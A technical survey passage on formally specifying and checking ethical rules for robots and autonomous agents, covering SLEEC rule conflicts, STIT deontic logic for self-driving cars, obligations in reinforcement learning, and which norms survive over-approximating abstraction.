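One way to find faults is to translate the rules into tock-CSP. CSP (communicating sequential processes) is a language for describing systems by the events they can take part in, and tock-CSP adds an event, *tock*, that marks the passing of one unit of time. The model checker FDR then compares the rules two at a time. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other. According to Calinescu and colleagues, this method detects the conflict between R2 and R3.

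Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts that involve three rules. Suppose we add a third rule to the two about calling support and leaving the user, which says that the robot must not leave within 30 minutes of a fall. After a fall, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks all the rules together. It translates them into a first-order logic that can quantify over events and compare their times. R2, for example, becomes "for every alarm there is a call no earlier than the alarm and no later than two minutes after it". To test a rule for vacuous conflict, the tool adds the statement that the rule's trigger occurs, and a solver searches for a trace that satisfies this statement and all the rules. If no such trace exists, the tool uses the solver's proof to highlight the clauses responsible.

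Situational conflicts are harder to find because the solver has to show that every continuation of some history breaks a rule. The time windows in SLEEC rules have no gaps, so the tool instead looks for a required event whose whole window lies inside periods when other rules forbid that event. With an alarm at minute 1, the window for calling runs from minute 1 to minute 3, inside the ban from minute 0 to minute 4. Any conflict found this way is real, but the tool misses conflicts in which no response is blocked directly.

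Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including ALMI, a forest-protection robot, a system for sorting emergency patients and one that monitors whether drivers are paying attention. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others had written 233 rules for them. The tool took less than a minute per system and found:

- no vacuous conflicts, probably because the writers had already reviewed the rules by hand;
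- 20 situational conflicts, of which 8 were in the driver-monitoring system and 3 in ALMI;
- 8 redundancies;
- 2 cases of over-restrictiveness, both in the driver-monitoring system;
- 38 cases of insufficiency, at least one in every system, and 6 more that the writers dismissed as spurious.

These figures add up to 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later version of the tool, reports 40 faults in 233 rules. These differences don't affect the main finding that rules can still contain many faults after careful review. Each situational conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures, so it would be hard for people to spot.

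The evidence that the tool helps its users is weaker. The people who wrote the rules and judged the results were co-authors of the paper, though they had not developed the tool. Kolyakov and colleagues tested a simplified display of the faults on four people. All four resolved faults faster with it than with the old display, but each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also autocompleted what they typed.

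### Checking a robot against the rules

A robot can still break the rules even when they have none of these faults. The designer therefore describes the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language that software can translate into tock-CSP. The model checker then tests whether this model conforms to the rules by checking a form of refinement. In its simplest form, refinement means that the rules allow every sequence of events the model can produce. Like a proof of a safety property, it covers everything the robot might do.

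Calinescu and colleagues give the example of engineers who mistakenly let ALMI finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The check against R3 fails and produces a counterexample:

| Tocks since the fall | Events |
|---|---|
| before the fall | it is mealtime, the robot informs the user and later fetches ingredients |
| 0 | the robot detects a person on the floor |
| 3 | the robot stops fetching ingredients |
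| 5 | the person assents and the robot calls emergency support |

Each tock is one minute, so the call was due by the fourth.

Measures such as "the user assents" complicate this check. Standard notions of conformance do not distinguish the robot's actions to carry out its mission from its actions to gather information, so they would also constrain how it gathers information, which is not the purpose of the rules. For example, a rule that applies above a certain temperature doesn't require the robot to have its own thermometer, since it might get the reading from elsewhere. Calinescu and colleagues therefore use a new notion of conformance that treats measures separately from other events, so that the rules constrain only how the robot responds to the information it has. A robot that wrongly registers a refusal as assent can thus conform to R3 and still call against the user's will.

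### The meaning of "unless"

Researchers disagree about how to read a rule with several exceptions. Townsend and colleagues, who introduced SLEEC rules, give the example of a user who asks a robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, begin with a single "unless". It is tempting to read "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" as implying that she stays away if she is in Rome. But one can add without contradiction that she may then attend remotely. They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "unless" as "if not". The full construction "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" becomes

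(¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ).

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object that Quine's reading makes "unless" equivalent to an inclusive "or", which they say leads to inconsistencies. They replace it with "if … then … else". This replacement makes little difference for rules that specify what to do in the exceptional case, because the formula above already means "if ψ then χ, else φ". However, their general template turns "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". Read literally, this applies the exception (c₁) only when the trigger (c₀) is absent. They avoid this mistake in the curtain example by rewriting the conditions.

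A more important disagreement is over how exceptions nest. Troquard and colleagues let a later exception count only if all the earlier ones hold. Feng and colleagues let the last exception that holds decide the outcome, whether or not the earlier ones hold. The curtain rule gives the same results on both readings, since the robot opens the curtains for a distressed user whether or not the user is dressed.

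The readings come apart in a rule from De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. Their robot supervises exercises for diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. When the patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions in this order:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage the patient.
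2. If the robot has already encouraged the patient, ask for the patient's wishes on the screen.
3. If the exercises have caused physical problems, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

Suppose a patient stops early because of pain and has not yet received any encouragement. On Feng and colleagues' reading, the third exception applies and the robot alerts the nurse. On Troquard and colleagues' reading, the third exception doesn't count because the second doesn't hold, so the robot encourages the patient to continue. De Sanctis and colleagues adopt this second reading to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary program. But the doctors and lawyers who write such rules may not notice that the order of the exceptions can stop the robot from alerting the nurse, so a tool should show them what the robot would do in cases like this one.

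Conditions such as "highly distressed" are also vague. Assadi and Inverardi compute a distress score between 0 and 1 from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and count a score above 0.6 as highly distressed. In their example the score is 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. Once the designer fixes the threshold, the condition is either true or false, and the logic of the rule stays the same.

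### Compiling and enforcing the rules

Troquard and colleagues compile SLEEC rules into classical propositional logic. The curtain rule becomes

(asks ∧ dressed → open) ∧ (asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → refuse ∧ explain) ∧ (asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open).

The atoms *open*, *refuse* and *explain* stand for obligations, not for what the robot does. In the logic, *open* and *refuse* do not contradict each other unless the designer states that they exclude each other.

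Each part of a compiled rule repeats the conditions of the earlier exceptions, so its length can grow with the square of the original's. Deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, even if every condition and response is a single atom or its negation, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The proof relies on the equivalence between "if not *a* then *c*, unless *b*" and "*a* or *b* or *c*". Deciding what follows from a list of such three-part statements is a standard hard problem. Troquard and colleagues also show that the problem becomes tractable if every condition is a negated atom and every response an unnegated one. For a robot with a few dozen rules, the worst case is unlikely to matter, since ordinary solvers handle much larger problems.

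De Sanctis and colleagues enforce the rules while the robot runs. A separate program monitors the robot's sensors, works out which obligations hold, and sends the robot corresponding tasks, which override its planned ones. The program can make the robot alert a nurse, which a guard that only blocks forbidden actions could not do. People can also change the rules without stopping the robot.

In 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, the program always selected the obligations that the rules required, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The expected answers came from the same reading of "unless" that the program uses, so the tests show only that the program applies this reading correctly. Because the tests simulated the robot's perception and actions, they do not show that a real robot would recognise the conditions or carry out the tasks in time. They also do not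 show whether a patient in pain should hear encouragement before the nurse arrives.

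## Obligations as an agent's best choices

People who write SLEEC rules state a robot's obligations directly. With STIT logic, a designer can instead specify what an agent could do and how good each outcome would be, and derive the obligations from that. Nuel Belnap and others developed the logic, and Horty added obligations to it.

### Moments, histories and actions

STIT logic represents time as a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree, equivalent to a run. "The car will crash" can be true on some histories through a moment and false on others, so the logic evaluates formulas at a moment on a particular history.

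An action is the set of histories it leaves open. At each moment, every history through that moment belongs to exactly one of the agent's available actions. *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning* (Lorini, 2013) describes two further conditions. The first is that agents are independent: any combination of actions, one from each agent, has at least one history in common, so no agent can take away another's options. The second is that an agent can't choose now between two histories that separate only later.

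Suppose a car is following another on a country road. It can keep its distance, tailgate or overtake, and the driver ahead can keep going or brake. If the model ends after these choices, it has six histories, two for each of the car's actions. A crash occurs only in the history where the car tailgates and the driver ahead brakes.

The formula [car stit: p] means "the car sees to it that p". It is true on a history if p is true on every history in the action that the car takes there. A car that keeps its distance sees to it that there is no crash. A tailgating car avoids a crash if the driver ahead keeps going, but it doesn't see to it that there is no crash, because the same action could have led to one.

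By this definition, an agent sees to everything inevitable. The deliberative version, [car dstit: p], excludes these cases by also requiring that p be false on some history through the moment.

### Dominance and obligation

In Horty's version, the six histories might have these values:

| The car's action | The driver ahead keeps going | The driver ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its distance | 6 | 5 |
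| Tailgate | 6 | 0 |
| Overtake | 9 | 3 |

One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. For the car, keeping its distance therefore dominates tailgating, and so does overtaking. Neither dominates the other, because overtaking is better if the driver ahead keeps going and worse if that driver brakes. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it, so the car has two optimal actions.

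The dominance ought, O[car stit: p], is true if every optimal action guarantees p. The car's two optimal actions are keeping its distance and overtaking. Both guarantee that it doesn't tailgate and that there is no crash, so the car ought to see to these two outcomes. It has no obligation to choose one action over the other, because both are optimal.

A simpler account would consider only the best histories. The best one here has the value 9, so on this account it ought to be that the car overtakes, although this is a gamble on what the other driver does. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Horty's 2001 book, *Agency and Deontic Logic*, explains that he introduced dominance to answer this gambling objection. But dominance often leaves the choice open. *Decisions in branching time* describes it as a relatively weak decision theory and defines stronger oughts, including one for decisions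 under risk.

Permission is again the dual of obligation, so the car has permission to see to it that p if it has no obligation to see to it that ¬p. This definition, from *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), requires only that some optimal action leaves p possible. *Algorithmic Ethics* explains permission more strongly, as being able to ensure p without violating any obligation. But if overtaking leads to an emergency stop when the driver ahead brakes, the definition gives the car "permission to see to it" that it makes an emergency stop, although none of its actions can ensure one.

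### Having an obligation and meeting it

The obligation not to tailgate is true on all six histories, including the two on which the car tailgates, because it depends on the car's options and their values, not on which action the car takes. The action determines whether the car meets the obligation.

A designer needs to check separately whether the car never tailgates and whether it has an obligation not to. As with the bathroom rule, a proof of G ¬tailgate doesn't establish an obligation. A proof of the obligation shows that the values favour the right actions, but a badly programmed car could still tailgate. The car meets all its obligations only if it always takes an optimal action.

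### What an agent must be able to do

The dominance ought implies a version of "ought implies can". If the agent has finitely many options, at least one action is optimal, and every optimal action guarantees what the agent ought to see to. The agent therefore has an action that guarantees it.

Philosophers disagree about how much "can" should require. van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, a study that goes back to a 2020 conference, compare ten versions. Applied to a car that ought to stop, they are:

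| Ought implies | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Logical possibility | The car isn't also obliged not to stop |
| Actual possibility | It stops on some history open now |
| Ability | Some action guarantees that it stops |
| Violability | It doesn't stop on some history open now |
| Refrainability | It can see to it that it doesn't see to stopping |
| Opportunity | Stopping and not stopping are both possible |
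| Ability and opportunity | Some action guarantees stopping, and not stopping is possible |
| Control | One action guarantees stopping and another guarantees not stopping |
| Normative possibility | It ought to be possible for the car to stop |
| Normative ability | It ought to be that some action guarantees stopping |

Van Berkel and Lyon replace values with a set of ideal worlds for each agent, because the ability version always holds under Horty's values. They then add conditions on the ideal worlds one at a time, which produces sixteen proof systems, some of them equivalent. The ability version implies the two versions about possibility, and normative ability is independent of all three. Violability and refrainability are equivalent in this logic, because an action that leaves failure open is one that doesn't guarantee success.

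With all the conditions in place, the logic is the same as that of the dominance ought. Inevitable things then count as obligatory, which is also a fault of the Anderson-Kanger reduction. Van Berkel and Lyon exclude such things by adding "and it could be otherwise" to the definition of an obligation. This makes the violability version true by definition, and they concede that the solution may seem ad hoc.

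A computer can also use their proof systems to test such claims. A program starts from the formula and works backwards through the rules, looking for a way to make it false. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the attempts together form a proof. If an attempt doesn't end in a contradiction, it describes a model in which the formula is false. In this way, van Berkel and Lyon show that consistent obligations don't imply normative ability.

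Such a search can go on forever, so *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) adds loop detection to ensure that it always ends. The result is the first decision procedure of this kind for deontic STIT logics. It produces a certificate that others can check, whether or not the formula is valid, and its applications include compliance checking. A designer can use it to check whether one obligation follows from others, but needs a model of the car to find out whether a particular car has an obligation.

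### Rules for self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply the dominance ought to self-driving cars. They reject plain temporal logic because it can't distinguish four statements: the car will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. If "ought" meant "always", every obligation would be met, and nothing sensible would follow from a violation.

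A violation atom avoids this problem, but Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also complain that temporal logic needs new atoms for each new concept. Their earlier paper, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), gives an example that uses the values of histories instead. A car ought to stay behind a slower one because overtaking risks a head-on collision. If it pulls out anyway, the best histories still open are those on which it returns to its lane, so it ought to return. The designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for this case.

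Their main case study is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division. It consists of rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out two of the six rules, "be careful in areas with limited visibility" and "if you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must", as too vague. They formalise the other four, shown here in simplified notation:

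| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone from behind | O[car stit: ¬rear-end] |
| Do not cut in recklessly | O[car stit: G ¬reckless] |
| Right of way is given, not taken | O[car stit: G(¬granted → ¬proceed)] |
| You need not wait forever for a perfect gap | if the car wants to change lanes, P[car stit: ¬[car dstit: wait]] |

The first obligation lapses when a collision is inevitable, because no action can then guarantee that the car avoids it. As an alternative, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest O[car stit: ¬[car dstit: rear-end]], which requires only that the car not deliberately ensure a collision. This version never lapses, but it is so weak that a tailgating car satisfies it, since tailgating makes a crash possible without guaranteeing one.

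Their first attempt at the right-of-way rule was that a car must not proceed unless every other car gives way. If a car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, this rule implies that it ought to see to it that all the others give way, which is unreasonable. They replaced the rule with the formula in the table, which has the same problem. "If the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed" is equivalent to "the car has been granted right of way or it does not proceed", so the formula implies that a car that can't avoid proceeding ought to see to it that others grant it right of way. They also add a group obligation, which requires the cars together to give somebody right of way so that traffic doesn't come to a standstill.

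The last rule is meant to permit assertive driving. In the formula, *wait* means that the car doesn't proceed until it has right of way. The car has permission not to insist on waiting, but it may still wait if its values favour waiting.

### Facilitating an accident

RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a driver who brakes repeatedly can cause the car behind to brake too, so that a third car hits the second. They write "the car facilitates an accident between others" as [car dstit: accident], and refraining from this as [car dstit: ¬[car dstit: accident]]. On their reading, RSS allows a car to refrain from this refraining. In STIT logic, refraining from refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so RSS allows the car to facilitate the accident.

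The rules do have this gap, but the derivation adds little to the observation that RSS contains no rule against such conduct. The formula is also too strong for the braking example, because repeated braking doesn't guarantee an accident. The drivers behind may all stop in time, so [car dstit: accident] is false even when an accident follows. Besides, one of the rules that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out says that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Read literally, that rule covers accidents between other cars.

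### How obligations carry over in time

If you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and you don't go today, then presumably you ought to go tomorrow. The dominance ought doesn't guarantee this. It doesn't even validate the simple principle that if you ought to see to it that p is true at the next moment, then at the next moment you ought to see to it that p. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give a counterexample in which the agent first takes a suboptimal action, after which p may be false in the best remaining histories.

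They prove that the principle and the one about the relative both hold if the agent acts optimally. In the case of the relative, if you ought to ensure a visit today or tomorrow, you act optimally, and you see to it that you don't visit today, then tomorrow you ought to visit.

These results are weaker than they look. If every optimal action guarantees a visit today or tomorrow, and the agent takes an optimal action that rules out a visit today, that action already guarantees a visit tomorrow. By tomorrow the visit is inevitable, and it is obligatory only because everything inevitable counts as obligatory. The simple principle is weak for the same reason.

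For agents that don't act optimally, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove a version of the principle about the relative with an extra condition on the values. Under this condition, if you have ruled out a visit today but can still ensure one tomorrow, all your optimal actions tomorrow ensure it. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. A designer who wants a duty to persist after it is violated has to choose values that make it persist, which is how the overtaking car came to have a duty to return to its lane.

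### Checking a highway controller

To check obligations automatically, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas model an agent as a finite graph in which each step has an action and a weight. The value of a history might be its lowest weight, such as the shortest time to a collision, or a sum in which later weights count for less. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each action available now, find the highest and lowest values of the histories that begin with it.
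2. Discard an action if even its highest value is below the lowest value of some other action. The remaining actions count as optimal.
3. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every history that begins with an optimal action satisfies the formula.

The second step compares each action's whole range instead of comparing the actions case by case. In the country-road example, the car's ranges are 5 to 6 for keeping its distance, 0 to 6 for tailgating and 3 to 9 for overtaking. These all overlap, so the algorithm would count tailgating as optimal, and the car would no longer be obliged not to tailgate. That result is correct if the driver ahead is just an unpredictable part of the environment, but not if the driver is a separate agent whose choices the car can consider one at a time.

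Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the algorithm on a controller that Alain Girault designed for joining and leaving a highway. If every car used it, there would be no collisions. But in their model, a reckless driver can hit the controlled car in almost any state. The model checker confirmed that the controlled car can reach the highway, can reach the exit within four steps, and has at least one history without a collision.

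But the car has no obligation to avoid collisions, or even to avoid one at the next step, except in the state where it has safely abandoned the manoeuvre. The dominance ought implies ability, and the car alone can't guarantee that nobody hits it. Even on the condition that no collision ever happens, the car has no obligation to ensure that none does. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the group. That follows from the definition, but a regulator would want each car to have a duty to reduce the risk, and this operator can't express such a duty.

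The car also had permission to drive assertively, but for a trivial reason. It waited for right of way whatever it did, so it could never *deliberately* see to it that it waited.

They then changed the model so that the other driver usually avoids a collision. The car can yield or not, and a crash happens only if the car doesn't yield and the other driver is aggressive. With a high weight on yielding, the car was obligated to avoid a collision at the next step and had no permission to drive assertively. When they changed the weights so that not yielding was also optimal, the car lost that obligation. It gained permission to drive assertively and to deliberately take right of way, which they describe as aggressive.

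### Expected value for learning agents

Even when a car can't guarantee safety, it can act to make safety likely. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a logic called expected act utilitarianism, in which an action is optimal if it has the highest expected value. If the driver ahead has a 10% chance of braking, the expected value is 5.9 for keeping a distance, 5.4 for tailgating and 8.4 for overtaking, so the car ought to overtake. If the chance of braking is above 60%, the car ought to keep its distance.

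Obligations can now include probabilities, as in "see to it that the chance of reaching the playground is at most 25%". The logic applies to Markov decision processes, the usual models for reinforcement learning, in which each action leads to various states with given probabilities and the agent collects rewards. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state.

The momentary definition, which considers only a single action, doesn't capture every obligation of an agent that follows a policy. Suppose the best plan is to take one action now and another later, and only the two together guarantee p. Under the momentary definition, the agent has no obligation to see to p, because it might choose badly after the first action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore adopt a strategic obligation, which requires whatever every optimal policy guarantees. The idea comes from Horty's chapter *Strategic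 Oughts* (2001), which uses it to analyse a debate about whether agents' obligations depend on what they will do later.

To check a strategic obligation, the program computes an optimal policy, deletes all other actions and tests the formula on the remaining model. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, each formula with a reported time took 21 to 25 seconds. If several policies are optimal, the program picks one, so it can report an obligation that the agent doesn't have.

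They also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation with a simulated drone in high wind. Each move has a 70% chance of success, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. A high reward at a checkpoint gives the drone a duty to reach that checkpoint at the next step with at least 70% probability. If it slips north instead, it ought to return to its starting point with at least 60% probability. They forced the drone north and confirmed that it then had the second obligation.

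This is a weak test because a drone that slips hasn't violated any obligation. It chose the action with a 70% chance of success, which is all its duty required, and was unlucky. The test shows that the drone's obligations adapt to where it is, but not what the drone ought to do after choosing wrongly.

### Changing the policy

In another version of the example, the drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It receives 10 points at the hospital and loses one everywhere else. Its best policy is worth 142 points, but the shortest route passes a playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%, so they adjusted the policy without changing the rewards.

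Three methods were compared. Mixing the most rewarding policy with the safest one didn't help, because the best acceptable mixture was the safest policy itself. Adjusting the policy towards safety and reward at the same time made the drone almost certain to avoid the playground, but reduced the policy's value to just under 110. The third method worked best. It improved safety whenever the probability of avoiding the playground was below 75% and improved reward whenever it was above, which kept the probability near 75% with a value of almost 120.

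Another experiment used 24 random grids in which the agent didn't know the rewards in advance. It had to avoid coins, worth five points each, with a probability above 75%. During training, a shield blocked any action that would break this requirement. An agent that learned only from rewards behaved safely with the shield, but without it, its chance of avoiding the coins fell below 20% on average. With the alternating method, the average chance rose but levelled off somewhat below 75%.

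Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead start from a policy that meets the probability requirement and improve it one state at a time. In each state, they consider only actions that keep the chance of success above the threshold, and switch to the one with the highest expected reward if it improves the policy. They state a theorem that the final policy meets the requirement and that no permissible change in a single state would improve it.

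As printed, the method doesn't guarantee the first part. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with a probability of at least 50%. It has a 50% chance of getting to a midpoint, from which its current action always succeeds, so it meets the requirement exactly. At the midpoint, a more rewarding action succeeds half the time. This action passes the test because its chance of success from the midpoint is 50%, but it lowers the chance of success from the start to 25%. A designer can repair the method by checking the probability from the initial state before accepting each change.

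The second part of the theorem guarantees only a local optimum, which can be far from the best policy. In a grid with six states, the method stopped at a policy worth 26.03 points, while the best acceptable one was worth 78.71. Occasional random changes helped, but under a stricter requirement on the same grid, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

### Errors in the values

If obligations follow from values, mistakes in the values produce mistaken obligations. The highway controller lost its duty to avoid a collision when the weights changed, although nothing in the car's surroundings had changed. The drone's case is worse, because its most rewarding policy almost always takes it over the playground. A strategic obligation is whatever the optimal policy guarantees, so the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground and even has an obligation to fly over it with high probability.

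Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept that rewards may fail to produce the right behaviour, since a reward function has to balance several requirements and is notoriously hard to design. They propose that the design team write down the ethical obligations separately and treat them as non-negotiable. The team can then check whether the optimal policy satisfies the obligations and change the policy if it doesn't. They argue that this makes the trade-offs more transparent than adjusting the rewards would.

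This is sensible engineering, but the obligation to avoid the playground now comes from the design team and not from the drone's values. Makarova and Abbas try to reconcile the two by supposing a second, implicit reward, which an agent maximises exactly when it meets its obligations. They never construct this reward, and they suspect that no step-by-step reward would work for some obligations. In those cases, the designer would need a logical formula to specify which histories are best, and could use that formula as the requirement instead. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this circularity and its conflict with the basic premise of obligation in STIT logic.

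The derived obligations are still useful for testing the rewards. If a car's weights imply that it may take right of way by force, or a drone's rewards imply that it ought to fly over children, the designer learns this before the agent acts on those weights or rewards.

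## What over-approximating abstraction preserves

An over-approximating abstraction contains every run of the real system and may add spurious ones. A requirement that holds in the abstraction also holds in the real system if removing runs can never make it false.

*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), which is about preserving a program's properties during compilation, calls such requirements subset-closed, meaning that if a set of runs meets the requirement, so does every subset. Any condition that applies to each run separately is subset-closed. "The robot can reach the kitchen" is not, because removing a run may remove the only one that gets there. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) adds that a translation preserves every requirement on sets of runs only if the behaviour stays exactly the same, so an abstraction that met this standard would have no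 spurious runs.

Méry and Merz (2007), in *Specification and Refinement of Access Control*, sorted norms along these lines for information systems that engineers develop by adding detail to an abstract model in stages. They treated prohibitions as safety properties, obligations as liveness properties, and a user's right to do something as a branching property requiring that the action be possible whenever the right holds. Adding detail preserves prohibitions and obligations but may not preserve rights. The same approach extends to choices between violations and to dominance oughts. The small models that follow come from the definitions, not from published examples.

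### Prohibitions

The bathroom rule is G ¬V, with V true where the robot and the man are both in the bathroom. Suppose the abstraction records only which room the robot is in. One abstract state then stands for two real ones, "in the bathroom with the man" and "alone in the bathroom". If the abstract state lacks the label V, G ¬V holds in the abstract model even for a robot that enters while the man is there. If it has the label, the proof fails even for a robot that enters only when the bathroom is empty. Failing to prove that a compliant robot follows the rule is less serious than proving that a robot follows it when it doesn't, so an abstract state must have the label V if any of its real states does.

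*The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) avoids the problem by merging only states with identical labels, which is stricter than necessary. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) requires merged states to agree only on a chosen set of atoms, and the preservation theorem then covers every universal formula that uses only those atoms. For the bathroom rule, the designer can merge states with different battery levels as long as they agree on V.

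When a formula has several atoms, the safe way to label a merged state depends on the role of each atom. G(night ∧ ¬alarm → ¬bedroom) is violated when *night* and *bedroom* are true and *alarm* is false. In a merged state, *night* and *bedroom* should each be true if they are true in *some* of the real states, but *alarm* should be true only if it is true in *all* of them. Otherwise, an alarm in one real state could hide violations in the others. Méry and Merz similarly distinguish positive and negative occurrences when they translate formulas from an abstract model to a more detailed one.

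It is usually better to work out V before merging states. For example, the states "man asleep, vacuum cleaner off" and "man awake, vacuum cleaner on" both comply with the rule against vacuuming while the man sleeps, so V is false in both and can be false in the merged state. If the designer merges the atoms first, the merged state has both *asleep* and *vacuuming* and looks like a violation.

### Deadlines and monitors

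When a norm has a deadline, whether a state is a violation depends on how the run reached it. Suppose the robot has a timer that rings every two minutes, and if the man falls, the robot must call for help by the next ring. In a small model, the man either falls or sits down, and then the timer rings while the robot does nothing. Both runs end in the same state, "ringing, no call", but only the run in which he fell breaks the norm.

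To save states, the designer might merge "falls" with "sits down" and drop the atom *fall*. A monitor added afterwards never registers a fall, so G ¬V holds in the abstract model although the real robot can break the norm. If the designer adds the monitor first, "ringing, no call" splits into two states, one with an obligation pending, where V is true, and one without. The merge is then harmless, because the merged state leads to both and the model checker finds the violation.

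If the abstract states keep all of the monitor's atoms, the monitor takes the same steps on a real run as on that run's abstract translation, so the designer can add the monitor before or after abstracting.

Once the monitor is in place, the abstraction should usually keep different values of its memory separate. If it merged them in "ringing, no call", the merged state would need the label V, and the designer could no longer prove compliance for any robot that reaches this state without a fall. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015), a paper on games with several agents, takes this precaution. Each game state has a component that starts at 0 and changes permanently once a player makes a move that worsens their own prospects. The abstraction merges game states only if they have the same value for this component.

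Merging clock values also causes false alarms. Suppose the robot must call within ten steps of a fall and always calls by the third. If the abstraction records only whether the clock is "running" or "expired", the abstract clock can expire one step after the fall, because "running" includes the value 9 and the real clock can go from 9 to 10. The abstract model then contains a violation that the real robot never commits. Keeping the exact count for the first three steps removes this false alarm.

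Other conditions on single runs carry over in the same way, including full and weak compliance with contrary-to-duty rules, compensation chains, severity thresholds such as G ¬V₅, and formulas compiled from defeasible rules. Obligations without a deadline also carry over, although spurious loops often prevent the proof. In G(fall → F call), *fall* should be true in a merged state if it is true in some of the real states, and *call* only if it is true in all of them.

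These conditions matter for learning agents too. Neufeld and colleagues describe a kind of shield that uses a simplified model of the environment and any adversaries in it to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a violation. If that model merges a violating state with a compliant one and drops the violation label, the shield will let the agent enter the violating state.

### Permissions

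A strong permission that makes an exception to a prohibition causes no new difficulty, since it is only a condition inside a universal formula, like *alarm* in the bedroom rule. A permission in the sense of an open option is different. Suppose the hall has a west end and an east end, and the only connection between them is a bathroom with two doors, where the man is taking a bath. The robot starts in the bedroom, and the abstraction merges the two ends of the hall:

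| Real step | Abstract step |
|---|---|
| bedroom → west hall | bedroom → hall |
| west hall → bathroom (V) | hall → bathroom (V) |
| bathroom (V) → east hall | bathroom (V) → hall |
| east hall → kitchen | hall → kitchen |
| kitchen → kitchen | kitchen → kitchen |

The abstract robot can go from the bedroom to the hall, on to the kitchen, and stay there. This run contains no violation, so the formula for a permitted option, E(¬V U (kitchen ∧ EG ¬V)), is true for the abstract robot. The real robot can only reach the kitchen by disturbing the man, so the formula is false for it. The error comes from one spurious option, stepping straight into the kitchen after arriving from the bedroom, and not from the labels, which are the same at both ends of the hall.

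If the formula is *false* in the abstract model, it is also false in the real system, because "there is no compliant way to the kitchen" is a universal claim. Similarly, if EG ¬V fails at an abstract state, every continuation from the corresponding real states contains a violation, so the conflict between norms is genuine. But these results need the opposite rule for labels, under which a merged state may have the label V only if *all* of its real states violate a norm. Otherwise the abstraction could hide a compliant run. A designer who wants to check both prohibitions and conflicts must either keep two versions of V or merge only states that agree on it.

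Refining the abstraction can refute a permission of this kind but can't confirm it unless the refined model is exact. To confirm that the option exists, the designer can take the abstract run that makes the formula true and try to reproduce it in the real system.

Permissions that must stay open throughout are harder still. "In every reachable state without a violation, the robot has a compliant way to the kitchen" combines A and E. A spurious step can make it true by supplying a missing route, or false by leading to a dead end that the real robot never reaches. Piribauer and Zschuppe study how the truth of CTL formulas changes as an abstraction becomes finer. They show that for some infinite systems and some formulas, however far the designer has refined a finite abstraction, one further refinement makes the formula true and another makes it false. A formula containing only E cannot behave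 like this, because once it is false, it stays false under further refinement. A standing permission has no such guarantee, because it combines A and E.

Rights can also fail because an action takes more steps in the detailed model. In Méry and Merz's example, a bank's clients have the right to make extra payments on a loan up to an agreed limit. The abstract model treats a payment as a single event. In the detailed model, the client applies and the bank then approves or rejects the application, so the client can no longer pay at once. Méry and Merz replace the original right with a right to apply and an obligation on the bank to eventually approve the payment if it is still within the limit. The bank can therefore reject the second of two applications that together exceed the limit. This is a sensible reading of the right, but only the obligation is a condition on runs. The right to apply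 is an open option, so the designer has to prove it again on each more detailed model.

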